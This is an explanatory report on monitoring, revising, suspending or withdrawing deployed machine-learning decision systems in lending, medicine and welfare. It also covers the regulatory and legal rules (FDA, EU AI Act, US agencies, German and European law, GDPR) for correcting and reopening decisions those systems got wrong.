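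The overall ranking also hid a difference between groups. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the typical score was about 0.35 for White pupils and 0.6 for others. A school that worked down the list would have reached the White pupils first.

Evidence of benefit is even rarer in medicine. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that developers had tested only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices to see whether they improve patients' health.

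### How organisations monitor their systems

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, including banks and online shops. Participants in six of the groups tracked the model's predictions, but participants in only four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. Two teams exempted a small share of cases from the system to see what would happen without it. Two others said regulation or business risk ruled this out.

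Participants often complained about false alarms. One team responded only when several signals changed together, such as missing data in an input and a shift in the predictions. This removes many false alarms, but it doesn't replace checking outcomes. At another company, a faulty filter removed a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed. A participant there said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Slack and their own contacts, so the counts don't show how common each practice is.

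For medical devices, Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release, citing earlier work. The figure comes from a review of 692 public approval summaries from 1995 to 2023, of which 62 contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in the summary, or describe a study and never finish it. So although the 9% is good evidence that the public can learn little from these summaries, it is only a weak indication of how many devices anyone monitors.

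*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of harmful events and 5.8% had been recalled. These rates are lower than those for comparable devices without AI. That could mean that AI devices fail less often, or that hospitals are less likely to notice when they do.

The FDA has so far mostly asked questions about monitoring AI devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked manufacturers and hospitals which measures they use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The request states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which is not guidance either. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency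 is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would protect patients only if the monitoring detected failures quickly. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that regulators still have no central way to track the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices, and that the FDA has commissioned a system to do so.

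## Revising, suspending or withdrawing the system

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If borrowers default more because living costs have risen, the lender may need a new model. If a software update made the system misread payslips, the lender only needs to undo the update. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause of a decline in performance before changing a model.

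### From a new threshold to withdrawal

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Fault it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The scores are sound, but the limit is too strict or too lenient | A stricter limit refuses more people who would have repaid |
| Recalibrate | The scores rank people well, but the risks are too high or too low | The ranking gets no better |
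| Retrain | The link between the data and the outcome has changed | It needs recent, reliable labels and can add new errors |
| Return to an earlier version | The latest update introduced a fault | Faults that the update had fixed come back |
| Send cases to people | The software fails on a group that staff can identify | Staff time, and reviewers may defer to the score |
| Suspend | Harm may continue while staff look for the cause | Every case depends on the fallback |
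| Withdraw | The system has the wrong target, does no good or is beyond repair | Whatever the system did well is lost |

A threshold can become wrong even if the scores remain accurate. The lender earns £200 on a repaid loan and loses £1,000 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a risk of 200/1,200, or 16.7%. If the loss on a default rises to £1,400, the break-even risk falls to 12.5%, and the lender should lower its 15% limit.

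Recalibration changes the scores by a simple formula, usually

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where the odds of a 5% risk are 5 to 95. If borrowers with a 5% score default at 6%, the lender can set b to 1 and a to 0.19, which multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 1.21. An applicant who used to score 12.7% now scores 15%. But the applicants stay in the same order, so this can't rescue a model that gave half the borrowers 2% and the other half 8% when both halves defaulted at 5%. The best formula would then set b to 0 and give everyone 5%, which is accurate on average but useless for choosing between applicants.

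Recalibration is enough for some models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends recalibrating first and retraining only if that fails.

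Retraining can achieve more, though the gain may be modest. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency patients from 2018 to 2023, after training it on data from the previous two years. Without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. Guan and colleagues also warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns from new patients gets worse at recognising rare conditions it used to handle.

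An organisation can return to an earlier version only if it has kept that version and can still supply the data the version needs. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends a rollback plan for every update. It also recommends setting limits in advance at which a laboratory suspends the software if safety is at risk.

Suspending the system also requires another way to decide applications. If staff need half an hour per application, reviewing 500 self-employed applicants a month takes 250 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take 5,000 hours, or more than 30 full-time employees. A lender without those employees would have to keep applicants waiting or use a cruder rule, which might make more mistakes than the software.

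### Retraining on records that the model has altered

If a wrong prediction brings about the outcome it predicts, retraining can make the mistake permanent.

Suppose 1,000 patients enter intensive care, and 100 of them would die whatever the doctors did. A model correctly predicts 80 of these deaths, but it also predicts death for 180 of the 900 patients who could survive, a false-positive rate of 20%. If the doctors believe every prediction and give those 180 patients only palliative care, they die too. The records now show 280 deaths, of which the model predicted 260, or 93%. If nobody had acted on its predictions, the model would have predicted only 80% of the deaths, so it seems to have improved.

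Engineers then retrain the model and choose a threshold that again gives a false-positive rate of 20% in the records, which count only 720 of the 900 as survivors. If the new model predicts death for patients like the other 180, plus 20% of patients like the 720, it is wrong about 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36%. Another round of retraining raises this to 49%.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this process with records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. When the simulated doctors followed every prediction, the false-positive rate rose with each update. The AUROC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A model that was never updated after 1997 did worse than one retrained on correct records, but better than one retrained on the altered ones.

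A large stock of older, unaffected records gives some protection. In one test by Adam and colleagues, the false-positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25.4% after 40 new cases, and that of a similar model rose from 20% to 45.6% after 30. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, the rate rose only from 5% to 5.1% after 440 new cases. The effect was also weaker when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment. Adam and colleagues call their main scenario a worst case, since real doctors don't follow every prediction and a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to death.

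Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked at what speeds up the damage:

- Threshold: the one that maximised a common accuracy measure gave a false-positive rate of 19% on the hospital data. A threshold with a rate of 9% led to better models in the long run.
- Complexity: with a false-positive rate of 20% at the start, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple model, because it could fit the false labels more closely.
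- Discarding old data: frequent updates did little extra harm when engineers kept all the earlier records, but considerable harm when they trained only on the latest ones.

They also tried to find the false labels and remove them. On a set of credit data, none of the three detection methods they compared did better than chance. On the hospital data, they got the best results with a cruder method, retraining without any of the patients for whom the model had predicted death. This also removes many correct records and leaves the new model fewer high-risk patients to learn from. A hospital can't discover the problem in a silent trial, because staff don't see the software's predictions and so can't act on them.

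The damage may be much smaller in practice. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. As with the score for emergency admissions, the contamination comes mainly from alerts that save patients. Colacci and colleagues followed up 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Each round of retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

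### When every update passes its test

A system can also get worse through updates that each pass a test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. If regulators accept a new drug that is slightly worse than the current one, then use it as the standard for the next, the last drug in a long series can be much worse than the first.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To be acceptable, a new version had to be better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

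In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each change was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive changes lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

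| Each new version must pass against | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All earlier approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing proposed updates only with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by more than 7 points in the first simulation. In the second, comparing them only with the first version let the software lose most of its later improvements. Comparing them with all earlier versions avoided both problems, but this stricter rule approved good updates somewhat more slowly in a further simulation where every proposal was a large improvement.

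*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes an example of the common rule, in software that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Its developers replace the current version if the new one's AUROC on recent data is at least as high. This is stricter than allowing a 5-point loss, and they also set minimum values for four other measures. But a slightly worse version can still pass by luck, and the next version then only has to match that one.

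Even the comparison with all earlier versions depends on a stable population. When Feng and colleagues made the versions' relative performance vary over time, bad updates passed during periods when they looked good. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that the earlier guarantees don't hold when the data change. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts might review the whole system every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

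### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which could not change without a new review. In 2019 it proposed letting a manufacturer submit two documents with the original application. One would describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and the other would explain how it will make and test them. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer could release updates that follow the plan without another review.

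Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such arrangements in December 2022, and the agency now calls them predetermined change control plans. In its guidance of December 2024, the agency also asks for an assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes. With a plan in place, a hospital needn't use a model with a known fault while the manufacturer waits for a new approval. But a poor test, once approved, can let through many poor updates, and Feng and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 proposal contained no specific design for the test. A plan should therefore name the versions that each update has to match, and *PRIME 2.0* adds that developers should repeat every test they ran before the first release.

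### Outcomes that arrive after the model has gone

If the lender replaces its model every six months, every twelve-month default count measures a model it no longer uses. A high count may reflect a fault the lender has already fixed. The lender can check by running the old applications through the current model and comparing the new scores with the known defaults. This works only for loans the old model approved, and only if the lender saved each application as it stood on the day of the decision. If it uses current credit histories instead, the data may include the missed payments that the model was supposed to predict.

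For every decision, the lender should record:

- the exact version of the model, the threshold and any other rules in force
- the data the model used, including the original documents
- the score, the final decision and any change that a member of staff made
- the outcome, when it arrives, and the date on which the lender learned of it

For every version of the system, the organization that runs it should keep the software, the dates of the training data, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.

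A lender that rents a language model from another company loses access to it when the provider retires it. Suppose the lender uses a model to read tax returns, the provider retires that model in March, and in November a refused applicant complains that the lender misread their income. The lender can still check for an error by comparing the recorded figure with the tax return, but it can't run the old model on other returns to see how often it made the same mistake. If the model also judged whether the applicant's business was stable, no document contains the right answer, so the lender can review that judgment only from what the model wrote at the time.

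The replacement model is a poor substitute for the old one. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers repeated radiology exam questions several months later. Some of this may be random variation, since a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that an update which improves a cloud service on average can still cause new errors in the systems that depend on it. Before the retirement date, the lender should run a large sample of past cases through both models, several times each, and save all the answers, along with the full instructions and settings it sent with each case.

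### Two systems that organisations switched off

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications to investigate for error or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the city reweighted the training data, and the difference shrank. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also increased the number of investigations and was little better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city abandoned the model later that year.

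The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning system in April 2020. The system used a model developed by Epic, a supplier of patient-record software. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and led to spurious alerts. Stronger evidence against the model appeared later. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in a test at a large academic centre, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

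The two organisations acted on different evidence. Amsterdam compared the model with its caseworkers to see whether it was better and fair. A few months of data were too little to measure the model's bias precisely, but the city only needed to conclude that the model had not shown enough benefit, not prove that it was harmful. In Michigan, staff could see the excess alerts immediately, but finding the missed patients required comparing the alerts with diagnoses.

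Modest evidence was enough in both cases because stopping caused little disruption. Caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, and doctors and nurses were already watching for sepsis. An organisation that has dismissed the people who used to do the work needs much stronger evidence to justify switching the software off, so it may keep a bad system for longer. The burden of proof also tends to shift to critics once a system is in general use. After hundreds of American hospitals had adopted Epic's model, critics had to show that it failed.

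### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and for assessing people's credit.

Providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs after sale, according to a written plan. If they have reason to think the system breaks the rules, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately and to inform the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also investigate the cause and notify the authorities. Article 73 gives them at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and two if the incident is among the most widespread. A rise in loan defaults would not count as a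 serious incident, but unlawful discrimination could.

Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents such a risk. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead. Many outcomes take longer than six months to appear. For example, an employer could lawfully delete the log of a hiring decision before anyone knows how the new employee has performed.

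Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

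It is less clear when the duties to monitor systems and report incidents apply, because the regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains them. Digital Policy Alert reads them as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the regulation did postpone the chapter that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to say which systems the duties could cover before that chapter applies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

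The law may also discourage revision. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving an old model unchanged, even if retraining would make it safer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs don't change.

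The European Commission's AI Office will handle part of the enforcement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to retain data and documents, which matters when a provider is about to retire a model.

### US federal agencies

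The broadest US federal rules cover the government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply with these practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

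This duty to stop is clearer than the AI Act's duty on deployers because it applies when safeguards are missing, even if no one has identified a danger. But the agency judges its own compliance, and one of its officials can waive the requirement.

The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, whose duties depend on their industry. Makers of medical devices must normally report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 days, twice as long as the AI Act generally allows. For banks, the revised guidance on models is not enforceable. If an American lender's model predicts 350 defaults and 560 occur, the lender may therefore decide whether to recalibrate, retrain or stop using the model, as long as it obeys the general laws on sound banking and fair lending.

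## When a decision about one person can be reopened

Repairing the lender's software does not help the 200 self-employed applicants it wrongly refused. The lender can offer them a loan now, because a private company is normally free to reverse a refusal. A public agency's decision, by contrast, generally stands once the time for challenging it has passed, even if the decision was wrong. This principle is called finality, and an agency needs a specific legal ground to depart from it.

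### Appeal, reopening, revocation and void decisions

A person who appeals a decision must do so before a deadline, but can usually cite any error. An American veteran who is refused a disability benefit has a year to appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then 120 days to go to court. Reopening happens after the decision has become final, and the grounds are narrower.

Revocation ends a decision that was lawful when the agency made it, normally because circumstances have changed. If a claimant finds a job, the agency stops the unemployment benefit without implying that the earlier payments were wrong. A void decision has a defect so serious that the decision never had any legal effect. The German Administrative Procedure Act, in a translation hosted by UNHCR, has separate sections on void decisions, on cancelling unlawful ones and on revoking lawful ones.

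| | Who can start it | When | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The person affected | Before a deadline | Usually any error |
| Reopening | The person or the agency | After the decision is final | A listed kind of error, new evidence or fraud |
| Revocation | Usually the agency | While the decision still has effects | Circumstances have changed |
| Void decision | Anyone it affects | At any time | A defect so grave that the decision never took effect |

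### Social Security in the United States

A Social Security decision becomes final if the claimant doesn't ask for a review in time. Under the regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, the agency may still reopen it, on its own initiative or at the claimant's request. The permitted grounds shrink as the decision gets older. Social Security Administration's *§ 404.988. Conditions for reopening* counts the time from the notice of the first decision:

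- within 12 months, for any reason
- within four years, for "good cause"
- at any time, for a list of special reasons, such as fraud or the discovery that someone the agency had recorded as dead is alive

eCFR's *§ 404.989 Good cause for reopening* defines good cause as new and material evidence, a clerical error in calculating the benefit, or an error that is plain from the evidence the agency already had. A new interpretation of the law is not enough by itself. For Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with little income, the Social Security Administration's *§ 416.1488. Conditions for reopening* allows two years to reopen a decision for good cause, instead of four.

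One of the special reasons for reopening a decision suits software faults well. If the decision went against the claimant, the agency can correct a clerical error, or an error clear from the evidence it considered, at any time. But the claimant can't insist on a correction, because reopening is discretionary even when someone supplies new and material evidence (Social Security Administration, 2015). Staff usually reopen a case that meets the conditions, according to the Social Security Administration's *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*.

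### Clear and unmistakable error

Veterans can demand a correction to a decision at any time, but only for a "clear and unmistakable error". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines this as an error without which the result would have been manifestly different, a conclusion on which reasonable people could not disagree. Reviewers may consider only the record and the law as they stood when the original decision was made. If they find such an error, the statute published by GovInfo requires them to correct the decision from its original date, which can mean decades of back payments.

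The U.S. Supreme Court's *George v. McDonough* (2022) shows how narrow the grounds for reopening a decision can be. Kevin George joined the Marines in 1975 without disclosing earlier schizophrenic episodes and had another within a week of starting training. The veterans' agency refused him a disability benefit because his illness had begun before his service, which a regulation then made a sufficient reason. The Board of Veterans' Appeals rejected his appeal in 1977. In 2003 the agency concluded that the statute also required it to prove that military service had not made the illness worse. In 2014 George asked the Board to correct its 1977 decision.

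The veteran lost by six votes to three. The majority held that the Board had correctly applied a regulation that was binding in 1977, and that a later change of interpretation can't make the Board's decision a clear and unmistakable error. Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that a court ruling on a statute only explains what the statute has always meant, so the regulation had always been void and a decision that relied on it was plainly wrong. The majority accepted his general principle but not his conclusion. A final decision can therefore stand even if the rule behind it was void. Justice Sotomayor, also dissenting, thought past practice was unclear on this point and would have resolved the doubt in the veteran's favour.

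### German social law

A refusal is much easier to correct under German social law. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018) reprints the statute with instructions for staff at the federal employment agency. If an agency withheld a benefit because it misapplied the law or had the facts wrong, it must cancel the decision, even after the deadline for appeals. Reviewers judge the refusal by the law and facts at the time it was made, but they use everything they know today, so a medical report that turns up years later can show that the refusal was unlawful. A claimant who deliberately gave false information loses the right to have a refusal cancelled retroactively. Purely procedural mistakes, such as failing to hear the claimant first, aren't grounds for cancelling a refusal.

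Back payments are limited to the four years before the start of the year in which the claimant asks for the correction. A claimant whose request arrives on 30 December 2018 can be paid from 1 January 2014. If the request arrives three days later, payments start from 1 January 2015, and the claimant loses a year of benefits. If all the disputed benefits date from before the four-year period, the agency doesn't have to cancel the refusal, according to a 2022 judgment reported by DGUV, the association of German accident insurers.

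Other German authorities have more discretion. The general Administrative Procedure Act lets them cancel an unlawful decision but doesn't always require them to, as the European Court of Justice's *Willy Kempter KG v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2008) explains. People can require an authority to reopen a decision only for reasons such as new evidence or a change in the facts or the law, and they must apply within three months of learning of the reason.

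### The European court and final decisions

*Kühne & Heitz v Productschap voor Pluimvee en Eieren* (2004), a European Court of Justice case, arose from a dispute over the customs category of some exported poultry parts. A Dutch authority had reclaimed export subsidies from Kühne & Heitz, which lost its case in the highest competent Dutch court in 1991. Three years later the European court adopted the company's reading of the rules in a different case, and the company asked for its money back.

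The European court held that EU law imposes no general duty to reopen final decisions. The Dutch authority nevertheless had to review this one, because four circumstances came together:

1. Dutch law gave the authority the power to reopen it.
2. It had become final through the judgment of a court of last resort.
3. That judgment misread EU law, and the Dutch court had not asked the European court for an interpretation.
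4. The company complained immediately after learning of the new ruling.

In *Kempter* the court added that the company itself did not need to have raised the point of EU law. It also found that EU law sets no time limit for requests to reopen a decision, although member states may set reasonable ones. The second condition matters most for automated decisions because it excludes anyone who let the deadline pass without going to court, as most people do when software refuses them something.

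The table applies the American and German benefit rules to three discoveries, each made six years after a refusal.

| Rules | The agency misread a document in its file | A new document shows that the facts were different | The agency now interprets the law differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | Can reopen | Too late, unless a special reason applies | Not a ground by itself |
| US veterans | Must correct if the result would clearly have been different | No clear error, but the veteran can file a new claim | Not a ground |
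| German social benefits | Must correct, with limited back payments | Must correct, with limited back payments | Must correct in some cases |

The last entry depends on where the new interpretation comes from. If the employment agency itself decides its old interpretation was mistaken, its instructions treat the earlier refusals as unlawful. If it changes its interpretation to follow settled case law from the Federal Social Court, a special rule limits the correction of final decisions to the period after the ruling.

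### The case for finality

An argument for leaving an old decision alone, even a wrong one, can run as follows:

1. People arrange their lives around decisions and need to know that they will last.
2. Reopening old cases takes staff and money away from new ones.
3. Evidence gets worse with time, so a second decision may be no more accurate than the first.
4. Disputes have to end, and deadlines for appeals would mean little if people could ignore them.

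Judges put particular weight on the fourth premise. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that exceptional forms of review could become a substitute for ordinary appeals, and the European Court of Justice linked finality to legal certainty.

Each premise looks different when one software fault has affected thousands of people. Reliance is a reason to protect someone who received a benefit, but few people plan their lives around having been wrongly refused one. Other people may rely on the refusal, though. If a hospital backdates a patient's waiting time on the kidney transplant list, that patient can move ahead of someone else.

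Correcting refusals takes much less staff time per case when they share a fault. If a reviewer needs ten hours to find out what went wrong in a single refusal, 5,000 unrelated refusals would take 50,000 hours. If the same fault caused all 5,000, engineers might need 400 hours to find it and staff half an hour to correct each file, for a total of 2,900 hours. Back payments don't shrink in the same way. At £2,000 per person, the agency would owe £10 million. It would need to plan those payments, but their size is a poor reason to withhold money that people are legally owed.

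Stored records weaken the third premise, because a tax return from 2020 is as readable now as it was then. They help much less if the decision depended on something nobody recorded, such as how a claimant walked into a medical examination.

The fourth premise is that people had a fair chance to appeal in time. But someone whose refusal letter didn't mention the misread income had no reason to appeal. An agency can also correct one identified fault without reopening every other argument about the case. Finality is therefore hardest to defend when an agency can prove the fault from documents it still has. It is still a good reason not to revisit a judgment call, such as whether a claimant's back pain was bad enough to prevent work, merely because a new reviewer might see it differently.

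### Reopening a decision against someone

Software can also pay people too much, and German law makes these mistakes considerably harder to correct. Under *§ 45 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden Verwaltungsaktes* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2018), an agency can't cancel an unlawful award if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection. Reliance usually deserves protection if the recipient has spent the money or made a commitment that would be unreasonably hard to undo. People lose this protection if they obtained the award by deception, gave false information intentionally or through gross negligence, or knew the award was wrong or failed to notice the error through gross negligence.

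The agency also faces time limits. It generally has two years to cancel an award of a continuing benefit, or ten if the recipient gave false information or should have known about the mistake. To reclaim past payments, it must also act within a year of learning the relevant facts, even in a case of fraud. In an example from the instructions, a man obtained a year of unemployment benefit by deception in 2015. The agency learned of it on 20 June 2017, but nobody acted until a member of staff came across the file the following May and gave the man until 25 June 2018 to respond. By then the year had passed, so the agency could no longer cancel the award.

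American rules have a similar imbalance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the veterans' agency can stop recognizing that a disability resulted from military service only if the government proves that the recognition was clearly and unmistakably wrong. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2025) still applies this rule. In Social Security, an error that is plain from the evidence can be corrected at any time only if the decision went against the claimant.

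The case for the imbalance is strong when the agency's software made the mistake. The agency could have tested the software, whereas the recipient may have had no means of checking the calculation. Under the German instructions, people who gave correct information may assume the agency processed it correctly. Repaying £5,000 is also likely to hurt a poor household far more than losing that sum would hurt the state.

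On the other side, the German instructions cite the agency's duty to follow the law, equal treatment of other claimants, and the principle that public money may be spent only for its legal purpose. They also warn that a mistake by the agency alone isn't enough to protect the recipient. Stopping future payments while leaving past ones alone meets most of both concerns. This works less well for a benefit in fixed supply, such as a place in social housing, because the person who should have had the place is still waiting.

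### When only statistics show that decisions were wrong

The lender's reviewers found errors in 12% of a random sample of the 2,700 refusals that nobody had appealed. This suggests that about 324 of the refusals were wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. If the lender reversed all 2,700, it would also lend to about 2,376 people it had been right to refuse.

A public agency with the same evidence would rarely have grounds to change a particular decision. The German statute requires the error to emerge in the individual case. The agency must act on its own initiative when it notices an error, for example while working on a file or after an audit, but it has no duty to recheck decisions regularly or, according to a legal commentary cited by the Federal Social Court in a ruling published by Omnilex (2017), to search its files for mistakes. The American standard for veterans is stricter still.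 According to a House report published by U.S. Congress, even an admitted error isn't enough unless it is absolutely clear that the result would have been different without it.

Reviewing a file requires much less justification than changing the decision. If a review costs £50, a wrong refusal costs the applicant £1,000, and each refusal has a 12% chance of being wrong, the average loss from not reviewing a refusal is £120, which is more than the review costs. The statistics can therefore justify reviewing all the files, and reviewers can then change some of the decisions based on the documents they find.

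The answer changes when the agency has to prove its case. Suppose it demands money back from everyone its software flags for fraud, and an audit finds that 60% of the flags are wrong. If a flag is the only evidence against someone, they probably didn't commit fraud. The agency should cancel every demand based only on a flag, even though about 40% of these people did commit fraud. By contrast, a person who applies for a benefit usually has to show that they qualify, and evidence that the software is unreliable doesn't show that they do.

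### When a newer model would have decided differently

A lender refused an applicant whose predicted default risk was 16%, because its limit was 15%. Its new model puts the same applicant's risk at 14%. On the better estimate the refusal was a mistake, but that doesn't make it the kind of error that reopens a final decision. The rules for veterans' benefits distinguish a clear error from a "difference of opinion", and a small difference between two models' estimates is more like a difference of opinion.

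If every new model were a ground for reopening a decision, a lender that retrains twice a year would have to reconsider its borderline cases each time. The next model might put the applicant back at 16%. The same principle would apply to people the old model approved, and few would want their loan or benefit to depend on the latest update.

The new model may still help expose a real error. The scores may differ because the old software misread the applicant's income, an error the lender can prove from documents, or because the old model discriminated by race or sex in breach of a law already in force when the lender decided. Rule-makers can also create a special ground for reopening decisions, as the American transplant network did when it required hospitals to correct waiting times calculated with the old kidney equation.

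The German approach of using today's knowledge works well for facts, such as whether someone was already disabled in 2019, but less well for forecasts, such as an applicant's risk of default. Nobody can look up what that risk really was, and if the applicant was refused, there is no repayment record either.

### When the decision was correct but harmful

Suppose a benefit ends when a claimant works more than 16 hours a week. A claimant works 17, the software stops the payments, and the claimant is evicted two months later. The software used the right facts and applied the rule correctly, so neither the veterans' standard nor the German statute on refusals would help the claimant.

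If serious harm were enough to reopen a decision, many correct refusals would qualify, because people apply for benefits when they need money. Something may still have gone wrong, though. The agency can look for facts it overlooked, invite a new application if the claimant's hours have fallen, or make a hardship payment if the law allows one. If the 16-hour limit regularly leads to evictions, the legislature can change it and decide whether the change also covers the past. Changing the limit would also help people who never complained, unlike an exception for one claimant.

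### The right to contest an automated decision

European data protection law lets people challenge automated decisions more directly, including those made by private companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that two of the three exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human.

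The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the EU rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Mills & Reeve, companies can now also use their "legitimate interests" to justify automated decisions, which the EU rules do not allow. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result and obtain a human review.

Unlike the reopening rules for public agencies, Article 22 has no list of errors that a person must prove, so a person can complain about either the misread income or the harsh rule. But it also sets no fixed period for asking and no standard for when the reviewer must change the decision, so the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer. National Law Review advises companies to check that reviewers have enough information and the authority to depart from the system's recommendation.

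The largest case so far is the Dutch data protection authority's fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, dated 17 August 2026. The authority found that Uber broke the ban on fully automated decisions and didn't tell drivers enough about them, according to its statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022. CNIL reports that the case began in 2020 with a complaint by a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

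Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber calls it disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a decision. The company has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or overturn the fine. An automated suspension is still automated if it is reviewed later, but the review could be relevant to whether one of the exceptions applied.

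Even if the fine stands, it won't settle whether a particular driver deserved to lose their account. Uber could have broken Article 22 by suspending a driver without human involvement, even if that driver had committed fraud. Only a review of each driver's file could settle the question, and it would now concern events between four and eight years old.

### The records that a review needs

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should design automated decisions so that someone can review them later. They base this on English administrative law, in which judges examine the whole process behind a public decision. They propose that organisations keep records of how a system was commissioned, designed, trained and tested, including its training data, and of its individual decisions and their consequences.

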